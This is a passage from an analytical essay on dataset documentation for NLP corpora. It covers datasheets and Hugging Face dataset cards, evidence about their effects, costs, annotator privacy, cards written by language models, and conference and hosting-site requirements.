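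When Boyd finally asked about ethics directly, every participant without a datasheet could name an issue. A reviewer might therefore get some of the benefit of a datasheet, with almost no extra work, by asking which other texts a score applies to. But the authors can answer well only if somebody recorded where the texts came from.

### Dataset cards and downloads

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 7,433 of them (30.9%) had a card with any text in it, but these accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five sections of the suggested template filled in, compared with 7.9% of the datasets with cards that nobody had downloaded.

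This doesn't show that better cards attract users. Just 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so the 95.0% is mostly due to the few most popular datasets having cards. Popularity may also improve a card, because users of a well-known dataset have a reason to fill in the card's gaps. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) explains that Hugging Face made this easy by letting community members edit the cards. Organisations with more staff may also produce both better cards and more popular datasets. Companies followed the template about twice as closely as individual academics did.

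Completeness is also different from quality. Yang and colleagues checked whether each section had any content and counted its words. In the 100 most downloaded cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Hugging Face's template came pre-filled with the words "More Information Needed", and Yang and colleagues do not mention excluding them, so some sections nobody had filled in may have counted as complete. Separately, five doctoral students rated 150 cards from 0 to 5. The average was 2.92 for the description of the dataset and 1.14 for guidance on using it. Yang and colleagues do not report whether the better-rated cards had more downloads.

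Yang and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of the dataset card section that explains how to load and use a dataset. They trained a BERT model to predict a dataset's download rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of its card. When they deleted the usage section from 567 cards, the average prediction fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732. They describe this as a 1.85% decrease in downloads, but it is a fall of 0.0185 in predicted rank, not a change in actual downloads. The model had learned only that cards with usage sections tend to belong to popular datasets, and this correlation does not show that the sections increase downloads.

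Yang and colleagues propose a better test, a randomised trial that adds usage sections to some dataset cards and not others. Even this trial would measure how popular a dataset is rather than whether people use it well. A clear card should sometimes reduce downloads of a sentiment corpus, because a developer who wants to classify clinic messages would learn that it contains only tweets about trending topics.

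### Effects on generalisation claims

Neither study measured whether documentation makes researchers more careful about which texts a score applies to, and nor did the studies from 2025 and 2026. Rondina and colleagues and Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted what authors document, while *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models write the documentation. The case that documentation leads to narrower and more accurate claims therefore rests on reasoning and examples.

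A fairly cheap experiment could test whether data statements affect how broadly practitioners think a model can be used. Researchers could show 80 NLP practitioners the same score for a model tested on Hausa tweets and also give half of them the corpus's data statement. Each participant would write a sentence on where the model could be used, and raters who did not know which group the participant was in would judge how broad the claim was.

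Some indirect evidence suggests that users need the information. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite a study of machine-learning projects in India, East and West Africa and the United States, in which poor documentation helped trigger data problems in 20% of 53 cases. Teams lost time on incorrect data and sometimes had to abandon a dataset. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice recordings or similar data. One needed to know the balance of men and women in a corpus, and reported sometimes having to dig for it and sometimes never finding it. Reid and Williams also examined the documentation of nine voice datasets and found it inadequate and hard to compare across datasets. A shared template would make comparison easier, even if each entry stayed short.

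### Time and money

Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet always takes time to write. They also warn that it may expose its makers to legal risk, for example by revealing proprietary information. McMillan-Major and colleagues worry that standard documentation could make it harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers to publish. Many teams working on low-resource languages fit that description. The Hugging Face figures are consistent with this concern, since cards from universities and research laboratories averaged 427 words and those from individual academics averaged 180.

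The main reply to the objection that documentation takes a lot of work is that most of that work comes from writing it late. McMillan-Major and Bender advise drafting it before data collection begins, because people forget the reasons for their decisions and have to reconstruct them. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet may save time later by answering questions that users would otherwise send to the dataset's creators.

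The time needed for documentation also looks smaller next to the rest of the work. The three Setswana annotators produced 10,695 labels in total, which at 9 to 20 seconds each is roughly 27 to 59 hours of labelling. Spending a full eight-hour day on a data statement would have added 14% to 30% to the labelling time, and a smaller share to the whole project. That is a real burden for unpaid students, but the entries that matter most to users, such as the dates, the search terms and the annotators' first languages, take only minutes if somebody writes them down at the time.

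Teams are more likely to document a dataset if doing so fits how they already work. Gebru and colleagues expect dataset makers to write datasheets only under that condition, and interviews by Heger and colleagues (2022) support them. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, they asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer datasheet questions. The practitioners' existing documentation was mostly ad hoc, and they wanted a format they could adapt and build into their usual process. For a small sentiment team, that process may involve little more than a spreadsheet and an annotation tool. The Setswana team's tool already recorded when each label was made, and it could also record the version of the guidelines.

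Teams need a reason to fill in even a quick documentation format. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research that found machine learning documentation often lacks a clear purpose or any organisational incentive. Teams get credit for publishing a corpus and for a model's score, but rarely for carefully listing what the corpus leaves out.

### Records that nobody checks

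Dataset makers can publish a data statement without anyone verifying it. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains. The makers of BookCorpus overstated how many different books it held, and a datasheet written by the same people might well have repeated the mistake. Documentation also goes out of date when a corpus changes, and McMillan-Major and colleagues warn that people may then make harmful decisions based on wrong information.

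Documentation could also reassure readers too much. One of Boyd's participants took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed the concerns about the data, but went on to read it critically. McMillan-Major and colleagues describe a related risk, that authors may document a known harm instead of doing anything about it.

The best argument for documentation is that readers can test a claim only if it is written down. Bandy and Vincent could find the error in BookCorpus because its makers had published a number. Anyone with a sentiment corpus can check its label counts or agreement score in the same way. Readers have to trust other entries, such as how many tweets the team discarded or whether the annotators worked separately. The Setswana corpus is an exception because its timestamps raise doubts about the team's account of independent labelling. Nobody could have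 raised those doubts if the team had released only the gold labels.

### Missing speakers and identifiable annotators

Makers of a tweet corpus usually cannot find out who wrote the tweets. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of most scraped data, but point out that demographic figures may exist for a group when they don't for its individual members. The Enron corpus of company emails, for instance, has no demographic details for individual employees, but there are figures for the workforce as a whole.

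McMillan-Major and Bender also recommend using studies of the wider population to estimate who wrote the texts. This works less well for tweets than for the Enron emails, where the writers and the workforce were largely the same people. A survey of South African Twitter users describes all of them, while a corpus includes only those whose tweets matched the search, and a few accounts may have written many of its tweets. The estimate is still useful if the corpus makers label it as an estimate.

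When dataset makers cannot even estimate a detail, they can still write "unknown", as McMillan-Major and Bender advise, rather than skip the record. One participant's reaction in Boyd's experiment supports this advice. The participant had been joking about how little the datasheet mattered, but after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, responded, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Reading that nobody knows who wrote the tweets could have a similar effect on someone about to describe a model as measuring the opinions of Setswana speakers.

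Details about annotators are easy to collect but may identify them. Suppose a corpus's documentation reports that two women and one man, all undergraduates in a named department, labelled it in 2025. Anyone in the department could probably work out who the man was. If the team has also released each annotator's labels, colleagues could see how he labelled every tweet about the government.

The ranges that McMillan-Major and Bender recommend for small groups offer limited protection here, since an age range of 20 to 23 still describes all three annotators. A team could protect them better by publishing only what is likely to affect the labels, such as first language, region and training, and by asking the annotators to approve the wording. It should also distinguish "withheld for privacy" from "unknown", because users can ask the makers about withheld details, such as whether the annotators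 came from the right region, but have nobody to ask about unknown ones.

### Cards written by language models

A language model can write a dataset card in seconds, but Gebru and colleagues reject automation for datasheets because they want the makers to reflect as they write and, if necessary, change how they collect or maintain the data. On this view, writing the datasheet matters at least as much as having it. Boyd's experiment did not test whether writing has this effect, because the participants read a datasheet that somebody else had written.

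Supporters of automation point to the number of datasets without adequate cards. Zhang and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face host over two million models and datasets, and that many of their creators lack the capacity to document them well. An earlier system, described by Liu, Li and colleagues in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), wrote model cards that were longer and more informative than human-written ones. Its developers name hallucination, or invented detail, as a limitation.

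For the larger test, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,541 papers, each with its code repository and Hugging Face page, and used several language models to write a reference card for each paper from all three sources. One model found the relevant passages, three small models each wrote a draft, and a larger model merged and checked the drafts. Ten models, including two that had helped to build the reference cards, then wrote the card from the paper alone. The table shows six of the ten.

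| Model | Quality of data cards (1–5) | Fields filled in, out of those in the reference card |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.30 | 70% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.06 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.83 | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.72 | 46% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.26 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.06 | 39% |

Three other language models scored the quality of a sample of 250 data cards on criteria such as accuracy and usefulness. All ten systems did worse on cards for datasets than on cards for models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to papers treating datasets as secondary. On average, the systems left out more than half of the expected fields on ethics and maintenance, which people also tend to neglect.

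The top score needs some caution. Qwen3-30B-A3B also found the passages for the reference cards, which may have helped it choose the same fields, and one of the three judges belongs to the same Qwen family. However, GPT-OSS-20B helped to edit the reference cards and still had the joint lowest quality score. Models produced the reference cards, and two human experts rated a sample of them between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5, which was better than the unedited drafts but not perfect.

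Newer models would probably leave fewer fields blank, but no model can extract information that a paper doesn't contain. The SAfriSenti paper gives no collection dates, so a generated card should list them as unknown. Filling in a plausible year would be worse than leaving the field blank. Zhang and colleagues want people to treat generated cards as drafts and check them.

Whether to write a dataset card by hand or generate it with a model depends partly on the age of the corpus. The argument for writing by hand is strong when a team is about to collect tweets, because a card generated from the finished paper comes too late to change the search terms or prompt anybody to save the discarded tweets. If the makers of an old corpus have moved on, nobody is left to reflect on how it was made, and a generated draft that a speaker of the language checks against the data is better than no card. A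 new team could also use a model for the routine parts, such as label counts and the order of cleaning steps, and write the rationale and limitations itself.

### What conferences and hosting sites have asked for

Conferences have mostly relied on asking authors questions. NeurIPS introduced a broader impact statement for each paper in 2020, and the main NLP conferences have used the ACL checklist since 2022, but reporting has risen modestly at most. Answering a checklist takes less work than writing a data statement, but someone who finds the corpus on a hosting site may never see the answers.

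Hosting sites have asked for less documentation. In 2021, Hugging Face encouraged people who added datasets to fill in as much of the dataset card as they could, according to McMillan-Major and colleagues. Some contributors had not made the dataset and lacked some of the information. The card was still optional in practice in March 2023, when 42% of the site's datasets had no card and another 27% had an empty one. IASSIST's *Data Sheets in Practice* (2024), a conference abstract from an association of data professionals, also describes using datasheet templates as voluntary. Stricter rules have been easier for smaller projects. GEM, a shared test of systems that generate text, made documentation part of contributing a dataset or model. Conferences and sites revise their rules often, so a team should read the current ones before planning its record.

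Templates seem to influence what people write about their datasets, but they rarely get people to describe the data's problems. Yang and colleagues compared Hugging Face cards with dataset pages on GitHub, a code-hosting site without a standard dataset template. They found that 34% of the Hugging Face cards described the structure of the data, compared with 9% of the GitHub pages. Only 8% of the cards and 2% of the GitHub pages covered limitations and biases.

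Narrower questions might work better. A site could ask for the collection period, the country and the annotators' first language, and accept "unknown" or "withheld" but not a blank. Uploaders could answer in a few minutes, and users could then search for corpora whose makers know when and where the texts were written.
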